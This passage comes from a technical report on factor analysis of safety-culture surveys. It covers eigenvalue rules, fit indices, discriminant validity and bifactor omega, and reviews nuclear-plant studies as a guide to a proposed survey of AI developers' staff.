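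Principal components analysis, which Edmondson used for psychological safety, differs from both. A component is a weighted sum of the items, so it includes their errors, whereas a factor leaves the errors out. The four items on one topic have factor loadings of 0.70, but their loadings on the first principal component are 0.79. Components are still useful for summarising data, but their loadings overestimate how well an item measures an underlying opinion.

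### The four models

Pretorius and Padmanabhanunni (2025), in *Dimensionality in confirmatory factor analysis is not in the eye of the beholder*, describe four models that researchers commonly compare when a questionnaire has both a total score and subscores. The table applies these models to the 16-item survey, which has 120 correlations and 16 variances, or 136 pieces of information. A model's degrees of freedom are 136 minus the number of values the software has to estimate, so a model with more degrees of freedom is more restrictive.

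| Model | What it would mean for staff's answers | Values to estimate | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | A single opinion of the employer's approach to safety lies behind every item | 32 | 104 |
| Correlated factors | Four related opinions, one for each topic | 38 | 98 |
| Second-order factor | Four opinions, which correlate only because an overall opinion influences each of them | 36 | 100 |
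| Bifactor | An overall opinion influences every item directly, and a separate factor for each topic accounts for what remains | 48 | 88 |

With factor correlations of 0.8, the one-factor model cannot reproduce both the correlation of 0.49 between items on the same factor and the correlation of 0.392 between items on different factors. Its closest approximation gives every item a loading of 0.64 and every pair of items a correlation of about 0.41. The other three models all reproduce the correlations exactly.

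In the second-order model, each of the four factors has a loading of √0.8, or 0.894, on the overall factor. The Schmid–Leiman transformation converts this to a bifactor model, in which each item has a loading of 0.7 × 0.894, or 0.626, on the general factor and √(0.49 − 0.392), or 0.313, on its own topic's factor. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* used this transformation to find out how much a questionnaire's subscales added to its total score.

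The topic factors mean different things in these models. In the correlated-factors model, the delay factor is a person's whole view of whether the company would wait. In the bifactor model, it is only the part of that view that their overall opinion does not predict. Someone who rates the company poorly on everything, but slightly less poorly on delay, would have a low delay score in the correlated-factors model and a high one in the bifactor model. An executive who didn't know which model produced a "delay score" could easily misread it.

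Real factor correlations are unlikely to be equal, so the second-order model may not fit them. Suppose leadership commitment and willingness to delay correlate at 0.9, psychological safety and deference to expertise also correlate at 0.9, and every other pair of factors correlates at 0.4. A single overall opinion cannot produce that pattern. The correlated-factors model would reproduce it, and the analyst would suspect two broad opinions, one of the people in charge and one of life in the team.

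The bifactor model usually fits best in published comparisons, partly because it has more parameters to adjust, so its better fit is weak evidence of how many distinct opinions staff hold.

### How many factors to keep

In an exploratory analysis, the analyst has to choose how many factors to extract, and most methods for choosing start with eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is the variance that one principal component accounts for, in units of one item's variance. This survey has 16 items, so its 16 eigenvalues add up to 16.

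With factor correlations of 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (3 × 0.49) + (12 × 0.392) = 7.17, and its component weights all the items equally. The next three are each 1 + (3 × 0.49) − (4 × 0.392) = 0.90, and their components contrast topics. The remaining 12 are each 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 and reflect differences between items on the same topic. With factor correlations of 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 5.41, the next three are each 1.49 and the rest are still 0.51.

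Kaiser's rule is to keep as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a component should account for more variance than a single item does. When the data come from four factors that correlate at 0.5, the rule correctly gives four, but when the factors correlate at 0.8, it gives only one. The result changes at a correlation of 0.75.

The result also depends on the length of the survey, even when employees' opinions are the same. With eight items per topic and the same factor correlations of 0.8, the second, third and fourth eigenvalues rise to 1.29, so the rule gives four factors.

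Kaiser's rule also regularly gives too many factors, according to *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, because sampling error pushes some eigenvalues above 1 even when no further factor exists.

Another method is to draw a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in order, and look for the point where the curve levels off. For the version with factor correlations of 0.8, the plot would show a large drop after the first eigenvalue and a small one after the fourth, so one analyst might keep one factor and another might keep four. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* (2025), on a survey of culture in physics departments, combined a scree plot with Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis, then compared several solutions to see which made most sense. This is sensible, but analysts could still prefer the structure they had in mind.

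Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with a comparison against random data:

1. Generate many sets of random numbers, for example 100, each with as many respondents and items as the real survey.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each set.
3. Keep the first factor if the first real eigenvalue is larger than the average first eigenvalue of the random sets, or larger than 95% of them.
4. Repeat this for the second eigenvalue, the third and so on, and stop at the first that falls short.

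*Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* gives an example, a factor analysis of 778 respondents' answers to 10 items on attitudes to euthanasia. The first eigenvalue was 5.139 (threshold 1.229), the second was 1.179 (threshold 1.163), and the third was 0.872 (threshold 1.116). The researchers kept the two factors whose eigenvalues exceeded their thresholds, though the second did so by only 0.016.

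*Risky Business* reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that parallel analysis consistently outperforms both Kaiser's rule and scree plots. But parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors for the 16-item survey when the factors correlate at 0.8. The second eigenvalue is then 0.90, which is too low for parallel analysis to count a second factor, because the eigenvalues of random data average 1 and the first few are above 1 in any finite sample.

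This failure comes from comparing the survey data with data that have no underlying factors. That comparison is reasonable for the first factor but doubtful for the second, as critics cited in *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* have argued. In a revised version, the analyst fits a one-factor model, simulates data from it and compares the observed second eigenvalue with the simulated ones. One-factor data resembling the 16-item survey would have a second eigenvalue of about 0.59 in a very large sample. The observed value of 0.90 is clearly higher, so the analyst would keep a second factor and test for a third.

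Pretorius and Padmanabhanunni mention a different shortcut, which treats a survey as measuring one thing if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. The ratio is 8.0 in the version whose factors correlate at 0.8 and 3.6 in the version whose factors correlate at 0.5, so both count as having one dimension, even though Kaiser's rule gives four factors for the second. Readers therefore learn little when a developer reports "one factor" without naming the method.

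### Fit indices and their cut-offs

Researchers test a confirmatory model by measuring how far the correlations it implies are from the observed ones. The basic measure is the chi-square statistic, which grows with both the size of the discrepancy and the number of respondents. In a large survey, the test rejects the model even when the discrepancy is trivial, so researchers also use indices that adjust for this.

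The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures misfit per degree of freedom. With N respondents, it equals √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], or zero if χ² is smaller than df. Lower values mean better fit. The CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model with a baseline in which no two items correlate. It equals 1 − (χ² − df for the model) / (χ² − df for the baseline), so 1 is the best value. The SRMR (standardized root mean square residual) is roughly the average absolute difference between the observed correlations and those the model implies.

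The most widely used cut-offs come from a 1999 simulation by Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler, who recommended an RMSEA of at most 0.06, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an SRMR of at most 0.08. Older conventions are looser. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* cites advice that an RMSEA between 0.05 and 0.08 indicates a "reasonably close" fit and that a CFI above 0.90 is enough.

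The table shows the results of fitting a one-factor model to the 16-item survey. The model is wrong in every row because the answers come from four factors.

| Factor correlations | Loadings | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.68 | 0.092 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.065 | 0.93 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.97 | 0.019 |

In the first row, the model fails every cut-off. In the second, it narrowly misses Hu and Bentler's cut-offs for RMSEA and CFI but meets the older ones. In the third, it meets them all. The last two rows differ only in the quality of the items. Worse items correlate more weakly, so the discrepancies that the indices measure are smaller. A developer with a carelessly written questionnaire would therefore find it easier to show that safety culture is a single construct.

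Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, found the same problem on a much larger scale, using almost six million simulated models. Some of these models wrongly imposed one factor on data from two factors that correlated at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and for them most indices showed worse fit as loadings increased. The indices also depended on the estimation method, among other things. Hu and Bentler had simulated three factors with five items each, and Groskurth and colleagues argue that Hu and Bentler's cut-offs hold only for surveys that closely resemble those conditions.

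They prefer to tailor the cut-offs to each setting. The analyst simulates data from the proposed model, and in some versions also from a plausible wrong one, then looks for a value that separates good fit from bad. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* is one such method.

Tailored cut-offs have not settled the dispute. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* calculated them for 34 models using two methods. Judged by the RMSEA, none of the models fitted well under one method and 14.3% did under the other. Tailored cut-offs can also be more lenient than traditional ones. In *Time for a Measurement Check-Up*, which examined questionnaires about relationship and sexual satisfaction, the models had mixed fit by traditional standards and good fit by tailored ones.

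Comparing rival models on the same answers is usually more informative than checking one model against a cut-off. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* compared models using answers from 562 respondents. A one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.110 and a CFI of 0.754, while a model with three correlated factors had an RMSEA of 0.074 and a CFI of 0.896. The three-factor model clearly describes the answers better, but whether it fits well enough depends on the index, because its RMSEA was acceptable by the older convention and its CFI was just short of 0.90. The correlations between its factors ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, and they are more informative than either index about how distinct the three parts are.

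### Testing whether two factors are the same

In a more direct test, the analyst fits the model twice, first with the correlation between two factors free and then with it set to 1, which makes the factors statistically the same. If chi-square rises by more than a critical value, the analyst rejects the idea that the factors are identical. The critical value is 3.84 for one correlation and 12.59 for the six correlations among four factors.

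In *Assessing Construct Validity in Math Achievement*, setting all six correlations between a test's four factors to 1 raised chi-square by 58.66, so the researchers concluded that the factors were distinct. For the 16-item survey with factor correlations of 0.8 and 300 respondents, the expected rise is about 136. Comparing chi-square this way would detect the difference between factors that Kaiser's rule and ordinary parallel analysis miss.

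However, the test also detects differences that hardly matter. If the factors correlated at 0.95, the expected rise in chi-square with 300 respondents would be about 17.5, still above the critical value. *Psychometric framework for coexistence with large carnivores* separated people's individual willingness to live alongside wolves from their collective willingness. The two correlated at 0.95, but setting the correlation to 1 raised chi-square by 27.44, which counts as evidence that they are distinct.

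Rönkkö and Cho think that whether the factor correlation is exactly 1 is the wrong question, because researchers usually want to know whether it is far enough below 1 for the two measures to be worth separating. They recommend checking the upper limit of the correlation's 95% confidence interval. If that limit is below 0.8, there is no evidence of a problem. The problem is marginal from 0.8 to 0.9, moderate from 0.9 to 1, and severe at 1 or above. These cutoffs reflect what researchers have tended to accept, and Rönkkö and Cho present them as guidelines that theory can override.

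If the estimated correlation between leadership commitment and willingness to delay were 0.8, the upper end of the interval would be somewhat higher, so the problem would be at least marginal. Under the guideline, it would probably still be safe to interpret the two as separate. If the upper end were 0.95, a developer should check whether other surveys had found the same overlap before interpreting them as separate.

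The test is also easy to get wrong. Software often sets a factor's scale by fixing one item's loading at 1, which leaves the factor's variance free, so setting the covariance of two such factors to 1 does not make their correlation 1. Rönkkö and Cho found signs that this mistake is fairly common. Merging the two factors avoids it. Of the articles they reviewed from the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 73 assessed whether measures were distinct, and 43 of those merged factors, which was the most common approach.

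Correlations between subscores cannot replace factor correlations, because random error lowers them. The average of four items with loadings of 0.7 has a reliability of 0.79, meaning that 79% of its variance is not error. If two factors correlate at 0.8, subscores with this reliability will correlate at only 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63. Even if the factors were identical, the subscores would correlate at only 0.79. A company that looked only at subscores could easily conclude that its survey measured two constructs when it measured one.

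The opposite error occurs when an item reflects two factors and the model allows for only one. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, some items on one factor also loaded on another. The true factor correlation was 0.7, but when the model omitted these extra loadings, the average estimate was 0.82 if a third of the factor's items had them and 0.89 if two thirds did. Delay items that ask about the company's leaders could well also load on leadership commitment. The analyst can estimate the extra loadings, but this makes the estimated factor correlation less precise.

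### Whether subscores are worth reporting

Even when two factors are distinct, reporting a separate score for each may not be justified. A bifactor model helps researchers decide because it divides the variance in the answers into a general part, a part specific to each topic, and error.

Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain together. It equals the sum of the squared loadings on the general factor divided by the sum of the squared loadings on all the factors. In the version with factor correlations of 0.8, each item's squared loading is 0.392 on the general factor and 0.098 on its topic factor, so the explained common variance is 0.392 / 0.49, or 80%.

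Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. Here the analyst adds up the loadings before squaring them, because a total score is a sum. The 16 general loadings of 0.626 add up to 10.02, and the square of that sum is 100.4. The variance of the total score is the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix, which is 114.8. Dividing 100.4 by 114.8 gives an omega hierarchical of 0.87. Another 5% of the variance comes from the four topics and 7% from error.

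The same calculation for one subscore uses only its four items. Their loadings on the topic's own factor add up to 1.25, the square of which is 1.57. The variance of the subscore is 9.88, so only 16% of the variance in the delay subscore, for example, is specific to delay.

| Share of variance | Factor correlations 0.8 | Factor correlations 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Common variance from the general factor (explained common variance) | 80% | 50% |
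| Total score: general factor (omega hierarchical) | 87% | 72% |
| Four-item subscore: general factor | 63% | 40% |
| Four-item subscore: its own topic (omega hierarchical for subscales) | 16% | 40% |
| Four-item subscore: error | 21% | 21% |

Omega hierarchical is still 72% when the factors correlate at only 0.5, because adding up 16 items reinforces what they all share while their specific parts partly cancel out. A high value supports using the total score but does not rule out separate factors worth reporting.

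By common rules of thumb, a questionnaire essentially measures one thing if its explained common variance is above 0.70 and its omega hierarchical is above 0.80. Pretorius and Padmanabhanunni applied these rules to a 30-item scale of cyberchondria, anxiety about one's health that online searches make worse. In data from 526 people, the general factor accounted for 79.6% of the common variance, almost the same as in the 16-item example, and the researchers concluded that the scale's four topics added nothing useful. They concluded this even though a bifactor model with the four topics had fitted better than its rivals, which might suggest that the scale measured several things.

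Their second case, a problem-solving questionnaire completed by 447 South African students, was less clear. Explained common variance was 63% and omega hierarchical was 0.75, both below the usual thresholds. The researchers then applied a more lenient rule for such cases, which requires only 60% and 0.70, and concluded that this questionnaire, too, was mainly one-dimensional. Since more than one rule is available, a developer should choose one before it sees the results.

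*The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* describes a specific share above 0.50 as generally acceptable for subscores. That standard is hard for a short survey to meet. With four items per topic and loadings of 0.7, the factors would have to correlate at 0.37 or less. Dueber's simulations suggest that a single threshold is too crude, because whether a subscore was strong enough to interpret also depended on its overall reliability and, to a lesser extent, on the number of factors.

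A simpler comparison is how well each score predicts a person's true opinion on a topic, such as whether the company would delay a release. With factor correlations of 0.5, the four-item delay subscore accounts for 79% of the variation in that opinion among staff, while the 16-item total accounts for 57%, so the subscore is clearly worth having. With factor correlations of 0.8, both figures are 79%, because the total's lower random error makes up for its 12 items on other topics. The developer then learns almost nothing extra from a separate delay score for each person.

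More items would help. With eight items per topic and factor correlations of 0.8, the delay subscore would account for 88% of the variation and the total for 82%. The share of the subscore that is specific to delay would rise only from 16% to 18%, and it cannot exceed 20% while the factors correlate at 0.8. A developer that judged its subscores only by their specific share would drop all four, even though each would now measure its topic better than the total does.

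## Results from nuclear power and other hazardous industries

Researchers have run factor analyses on safety surveys since 1980, mostly in factories, on building sites and in nuclear plants. They have found anywhere from one to 28 factors. Workplaces differ, but much of this spread comes from how researchers wrote the questions and decided how many factors to keep. None of these surveys covered an AI developer.

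### Early attempts to repeat Zohar's result

Zohar's 1980 questionnaire for Israeli factory workers had 40 items. Zohar reported eight dimensions, including managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of the pace of work and the status of the safety officer. When Brown and Holmes tried the questionnaire on American factory workers in 1986, they did not find the same eight dimensions. They settled on three: how much managers cared about workers' well-being, what managers did about it, and how dangerous workers thought their jobs were. In 1991, Dedobbeleer and Béland tested these three on construction workers and preferred two, management's commitment to safety and workers' involvement in it.

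Dedobbeleer and Béland used only nine items, which could hardly have produced eight factors, whatever the workers thought. Their two-factor result therefore doesn't show that the rest of Zohar's eight dimensions were noise.

In 1995, Coyle and colleagues published a survey of two similar Australian organisations that used the same questionnaire but found seven factors in one and three in the other. A factor structure found at one AI developer may therefore not hold at another. The difference in the number of factors may exaggerate how differently the two groups of staff thought, however, because a small change in the correlations can make the number of factors jump. This happens under Kaiser's rule in the 16-item example when the factor correlations pass 0.75.

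In 2000, Flin and colleagues compared the themes of 18 published questionnaires. Management, the organisation's safety system and attitudes to risk each appeared in about two thirds of them, and work pressure and competence also recurred. This is weaker evidence than recurring factors would be, because Flin and colleagues had to judge which differently named scales belonged together. Deference to expertise was not among the main themes, and the closest theme to willingness to delay was work pressure.

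### Nine factors in American nuclear plants

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at 63 US nuclear plants, 97% of those then operating. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant in the summer of 2010 and kept 2,876 responses, an average of 46 per plant. Respondents rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale with a "don't know" option.

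According to a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, the 110 items began as a 73-item survey based on the safety principles of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Koves, a psychologist at the institute, compared the survey with a list of traits that an expert workshop had drawn up a few months earlier and checked that each trait had at least five or six questions. Communication had too few, so he wrote more. NRC staff then added items from their inspection programme and from surveys in other industries.

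The analysis had three stages:

1. The researchers split the respondents into two random halves and ran a principal components analysis on one of them. They kept nine components that they could interpret, which together accounted for 58% of the variance.
2. They cut 50 items. Reasons for dropping an item included many missing or "do not know" answers, weak correlations with all the other items, and near-duplication of another item on the same factor.
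3. They fitted a confirmatory model to the remaining 60 items, using the other half of the respondents.

The nine-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.05, which meets Hu and Bentler's cut-off of 0.06, but its CFI of 0.88 misses even the older standard of 0.90. Morrow and colleagues call the fit adequate. Nine factors describe the data tolerably, but Morrow and colleagues do not report how well a one-factor model fitted the same answers, so it is unclear how much worse a single factor would have done.

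The second stage may also have favoured a general factor, because dropping items that correlate weakly with the others removes those most likely to measure something separate. In an AI developer's survey, a single item on willingness to delay could be dropped simply because no other item covered the same subject.

The table lists the nine factors. The correlations are between plants' average scores.

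| Factor | Items | Alpha | Correlation with management commitment | Correlation with total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | 20 | 0.96 | – | 0.98 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 6 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Decision-making | 5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Supervisor responsibility for safety | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Questioning attitude | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
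| Safety communication | 7 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Personal responsibility for safety | 3 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Prioritizing safety | 4 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Training quality | 3 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Of the four topics proposed for AI developers, all but deference to expertise have a rough counterpart among the nuclear factors. Management commitment is close to leadership commitment. Willingness to raise concerns resembles psychological safety, with items such as not being afraid to report one's own mistake to a supervisor. Prioritizing safety, which includes an item on whether nuclear safety comes before production goals, is closest to willingness to delay. Across plants, the correlations between these three factors range from 0.79 to 0.86.

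### How far the nine factors overlap

Excluding personal responsibility, the correlations among the factors range from 0.64 to 0.93. These correlations were calculated across plants rather than individuals, so they don't show that staff could barely tell the topics apart. The significance marks in the published table show that the unit was the plant. Correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 are marked as significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which is right for 63 plants. With 2,876 individuals, a correlation as low as 0.05 would be significant at the 1% level.

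Plant averages on different topics can correlate even when employees distinguish the topics well, as Edmondson's team averages for psychological safety and learning did. A badly run plant may be bad at most things, so staff who rate each one separately and accurately would still give mostly low scores. The confirmatory model must have produced estimates of the correlations between factors at the individual level, but the researchers did not publish them.

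The factors' correlations with the total score are even less informative, because the total includes each factor's own items. Management commitment has 20 of the 60 items. If its average were unrelated to the average of the other 40 items, and the two varied equally, it would still correlate with the total at about 0.45. For a factor with three items, the same calculation gives 0.05.

The total's alpha of 0.98 owes much to the survey's length, since 60 items with an average correlation of only 0.25 would already reach 0.95. But the published alphas do allow a rough estimate of the overlap among individuals. Working backwards through the formula for alpha:

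- The alphas of the nine factors imply that two items on the same factor correlate at about 0.54 on average.
- The total's alpha implies an average of about 0.45 across all pairs of items.
- This leaves about 0.43 for two items on different factors.

Dividing 0.43 by 0.54 gives an average factor correlation of about 0.8, the same as in the version of the 16-item example where separate scores added almost nothing. But this result is very sensitive to rounding. An alpha printed as 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, and with similar rounding in the factors' own alphas, the average correlation could be anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.

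Barnes, who worked at the regulator and was one of the researchers who published the nine factors, thought the overlap between them was large. In the NRC transcript, she calls safety culture a "fairly unitary concept" and compares it to intelligence, where people who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on numerical ones. She sees management, supervisors and freedom to raise concerns as parts of safety culture, with a big general factor behind them all. Nine factors can exist alongside a general one, as in second-order and bifactor models, but the study tested neither model.

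Koves was more surprised that two topics stayed separate. He told the same meeting that he had expected feeling respected at work and being willing to raise concerns to form one factor, because people who feel respected would naturally speak up. Instead, respect was part of the management factor, and willingness to raise concerns formed its own factor. This is some evidence that staff can distinguish how leaders treat them from whether it is safe to speak, which supports treating leadership commitment and psychological safety as separate factors. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported the correlation between the two factors among individuals.

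Personal responsibility correlates only 0.26 to 0.48 with the other factors. Almost everyone agreed with one of its items, which states that it is the respondent's responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns, and the average for the factor was 6.54 out of 7. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people rate their own attitudes more favourably than their colleagues' or their employer's, and they doubt that the factor is a useful indicator of safety culture. Plants also differed less on this factor than on any other, which limits how strongly its averages can correlate with other measures. Its low correlations therefore don't prove that safety culture has at least two dimensions. An item asking AI developers' staff about their own willingness to postpone a launch could also draw agreement from almost everyone and be a poor indicator of safety culture.

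### Questioning attitude and reports to the regulator

If two factors relate differently to something outside the survey, that is a further reason to treat them as separate. The American study compared each plant's scores with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. These included the number of allegations, which are safety concerns that plant workers take to the regulator, and the rate of unplanned scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns. A negative correlation with either measure means that plants with better scores had fewer allegations or scrams.

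| Score | Allegations, 2010 | Allegations, 2011 | Unplanned scrams, 2010 | Unplanned scrams, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Management commitment | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Questioning attitude | −0.41 | −0.48 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Prioritizing safety | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
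| Training quality | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.46 | −0.09 |

Questioning attitude, which covers whether staff promptly spot and report problems, had a correlation of −0.41 with allegations to the regulator in 2010, compared with −0.21 for the total score. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees who go to the regulator may have lost confidence in their plant's own process for resolving concerns. The closest equivalent to these allegations at an AI developer would be employees taking concerns to the authorities.

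With 63 plants, a correlation of −0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.60 to −0.18, which includes −0.21. But both correlations come from the same plants, and questioning attitude and the total correlate at 0.87, so chance should shift both correlations in the same direction. Williams's test accounts for this. For 2010, it gives a t of about 3.5 with 60 degrees of freedom, which would be very unlikely if the two true correlations were equal. For 2011, the gap between −0.48 and −0.36 gives a t of about 2.1, just past the usual threshold for significance.

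The 2010 figure is less secure than the test implies. The average plant had six allegations that year, but one plant had 66 and accounts for about 81% of the variance in allegations. Each standard deviation by which that plant fell below the average on a score contributed about −0.11 to that score's correlation with allegations. If the plant was one standard deviation further below average on questioning attitude than on the total, that difference would explain more than half of the gap between −0.41 and −0.21. The researchers do not report the correlations without this plant.

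In the NRC transcript, the subcommittee chair warned that a single data point could be driving a correlation involving scrams. That warning turned out to apply better to allegations. The survey's timing is also a complication, because it ran from June to August 2010, after some of that year's allegations had been made. Workers at a plant where dozens had already complained to the regulator may have answered differently as a result.

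The 2011 figures avoid both problems, because the highest count that year was 16 and the allegations came after the survey. However, questioning attitude attracts attention because it had the strongest result of nine factors, and its t of 2.1 would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons. Still, it had the strongest result in both years, and Koves told the subcommittee that in earlier research with a different company's survey, a factor about passive culture, roughly the opposite of a questioning attitude, also had the strongest correlations with plant performance.

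Training quality had the strongest correlation with unplanned scrams of any factor in 2010, at −0.46, but this weakened to −0.09 in 2011. The total score's correlation with scrams was steadier, going from −0.37 to −0.27. The 2011 result gives little support for concluding from the 2010 data that training prevents scrams.

Morrow and colleagues also entered all nine factors into one regression. Together the factors explained 52% of the variance in allegations in 2010 and 48% in 2011, or 43% and 39% after adjusting for the number of factors. The total score alone explained 4% and 13%. The improvement is large, and no single extreme plant can account for it in 2011. For most of the other measures, the nine factors explained little or none of the variance in 2011 after the same adjustment.

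The individual coefficients in these regressions are hard to interpret. For 2010, questioning attitude had a standardized coefficient of −1.11, larger in size than any correlation can be, while prioritizing safety had one of +0.48. Taken literally, the second coefficient means that among plants with the same scores on everything else, those that scored higher on putting safety ahead of production had more allegations. Such sign reversals are common when predictors overlap heavily, because the regression then depends on small differences between nearly identical scores. A developer might reasonably conclude that scores on separate topics can hold information that the total loses, but it could not use these coefficients to decide which topic to work on.

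### Results from Spain, Sweden and Britain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) models safety culture as 37 attributes in five dimensions: safety is a clearly recognised value, leadership for safety is clear, accountability for safety is clear, safety is part of all activities, and safety is driven by learning. In *Safety Culture Assessment in High Reliability Organizations*, López de Castro (2017) tested this model in three studies, which he had first published with colleagues in 2013.

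Three studies tested the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model of safety culture, which groups 37 attributes into five dimensions. In the first two, participants sorted the attributes into the dimensions. The 290 students matched the IAEA's placement for an average of 13 attributes, compared with the seven or eight expected from guessing. The 48 experts in organisational behaviour averaged 17. Only one expert put "a questioning attitude prevails at all organizational levels" under learning, where the IAEA places it. In the third study, a single dimension fitted answers from 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant better than the IAEA's five.

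The Spanish result is the clearest evidence from the nuclear industry for a single factor, but the sorting studies weaken it. If experts cannot tell which attributes belong together, the five-factor model probably assigns many items to the wrong factors, and would fit badly even if the workers held several distinct views. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the IAEA's grouping than for a single factor. A fairer test would compare a single factor with the grouping that best fits the answers, then check that grouping on new respondents.

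Swedish researchers did check a structure on new respondents. Rollenhagen, Westerlund and Näswall (2013), in *Professional subcultures in nuclear power plants*, ran an exploratory analysis at one plant and found six factors, which explained 56% of the variance:

- safety management
- change management and learning from experience
- the immediate working group
- knowledge and participation
- occupational safety
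- resources

The six-factor model also fit acceptably at two other plants, each tested separately. This is a harder test than the American one, where the two random halves came from the same 63 plants and were bound to resemble each other. The test still covers only one industry in one country.

Safety management and resources were separate factors in the Swedish results, although the definition of leadership commitment used here for AI developers covers both what leaders say about safety and the money they provide for it. If staff at an AI company made the same distinction, items on computing power for safety teams might load on a different factor from items on what executives say.

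The most recent of these surveys is British, and the regulator's six dimensions are based on it. In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues began with a literature review and interviews, then had 14 workers think aloud as they completed a draft. The workers kept saying that their answers would depend on which leaders the question meant, so the researchers wrote separate items for senior leaders and line managers. This version had 90 items, grouped into six dimensions and 20 narrower parts.

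The first survey drew 952 responses from eight organisations. The fit table lists "NC" instead of figures for the 20-part model, which probably means the software could not reach a solution. The researchers merged some parts and dropped 22 items. The revised version, with 17 parts in seven dimensions, had a CFI of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.05.

The researchers tested this version on a second survey, with 3,480 responses from 15 organisations. Its CFI fell to 0.90 and its RMSEA rose to 0.07. They then merged compliance into reporting and dropped eight more items. The resulting version has 15 parts in six dimensions, with a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.06. A model adjusted to suit one set of answers usually fits the next set less well, as happened here, and the final version has not yet been tested on new data.

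Siegl and colleagues report that all the dimensions are distinct. In the first survey, correlations between parts of different dimensions ranged from 0.33 to 0.85, and those between parts of the same dimension from 0.49 to 0.90. The first range is lower, as they note, but the two overlap from 0.49 to 0.85, so some parts of different dimensions correlated more strongly than some parts of the same dimension. The published fit tables do not include a one-factor model. The evidence supports several related perceptions but is less decisive about the boundaries between them.

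The split between senior leaders and line managers looks better supported. Ratings of line managers correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with an existing safety climate scale, and ratings of senior leaders at only 0.54 to 0.58. Edmondson's psychological safety was also most strongly linked to ratings of line managers. Management and supervisors formed separate factors at the Japanese hospital too. These results strengthen the case for asking AI developers' staff separately about their own manager and top executives.

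The British researchers also had 67 inspectors rate the safety performance of the 15 organisations. Organisations with high ratings scored significantly better than those with medium ratings on senior leadership, accountability and reporting, but not on line management, immersion or challenge. This is weak evidence that the dimensions are distinct, because a difference can be significant on one dimension and not on another even when the true differences are almost equal, and the high and medium groups came from only 15 organisations.

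### Why the counts differ

The surveys differ in length, which limits how many factors each can yield. Lee (2000), in *Assessing safety culture in nuclear power stations*, used 120 items at three stations, and principal components analysis gave 28 factors, or about four items for each. A 20-item questionnaire could not have produced that many. Twenty-four of the factors correlated with at least one of nine measures of accident history. If the nine measures were independent and Lee tested each at the 5% level, a factor unrelated to accidents would have a 37% chance of correlating with at least one, so about 10 of 28 such factors would do so by chance. Twenty-four is well above that, but the excess could come from a single general opinion that influenced all 28 factors and was itself related to accidents.

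The factors found depend as much on a survey's content as on its length. *An analysis of safety culture attitudes in a highly regulated environment* reports on a 60-item survey of staff at two British nuclear plants, in which six factors appeared among both shop-floor workers and managers. One of the six was job satisfaction, which is not a factor in the American survey. This is probably because the British questionnaire had enough questions about job satisfaction, not because British nuclear workers separate it from safety more sharply than American ones do. Communication appears as a factor in the American survey partly because Koves noticed that it was missing and wrote questions on it.

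| Survey | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | 120 | 28 components |
| Morrow and colleagues | 110, cut to 60 | 9 factors |
| Siegl and colleagues | 90, cut to 60 | 6 dimensions with 15 parts |
| López de Castro | based on 37 attributes | 1 dimension fitted better than 5 |

The researchers also had different aims. Lee wanted a comprehensive picture of the three stations, which favours keeping many factors. Koves looked for factors that he could interpret, and described the method as reducing the correlations between them. Such an analysis tends to spread a general factor across several narrower ones. López de Castro tested whether the answers fit a model fixed in advance. These approaches could easily have produced three different numbers of factors from the same data.

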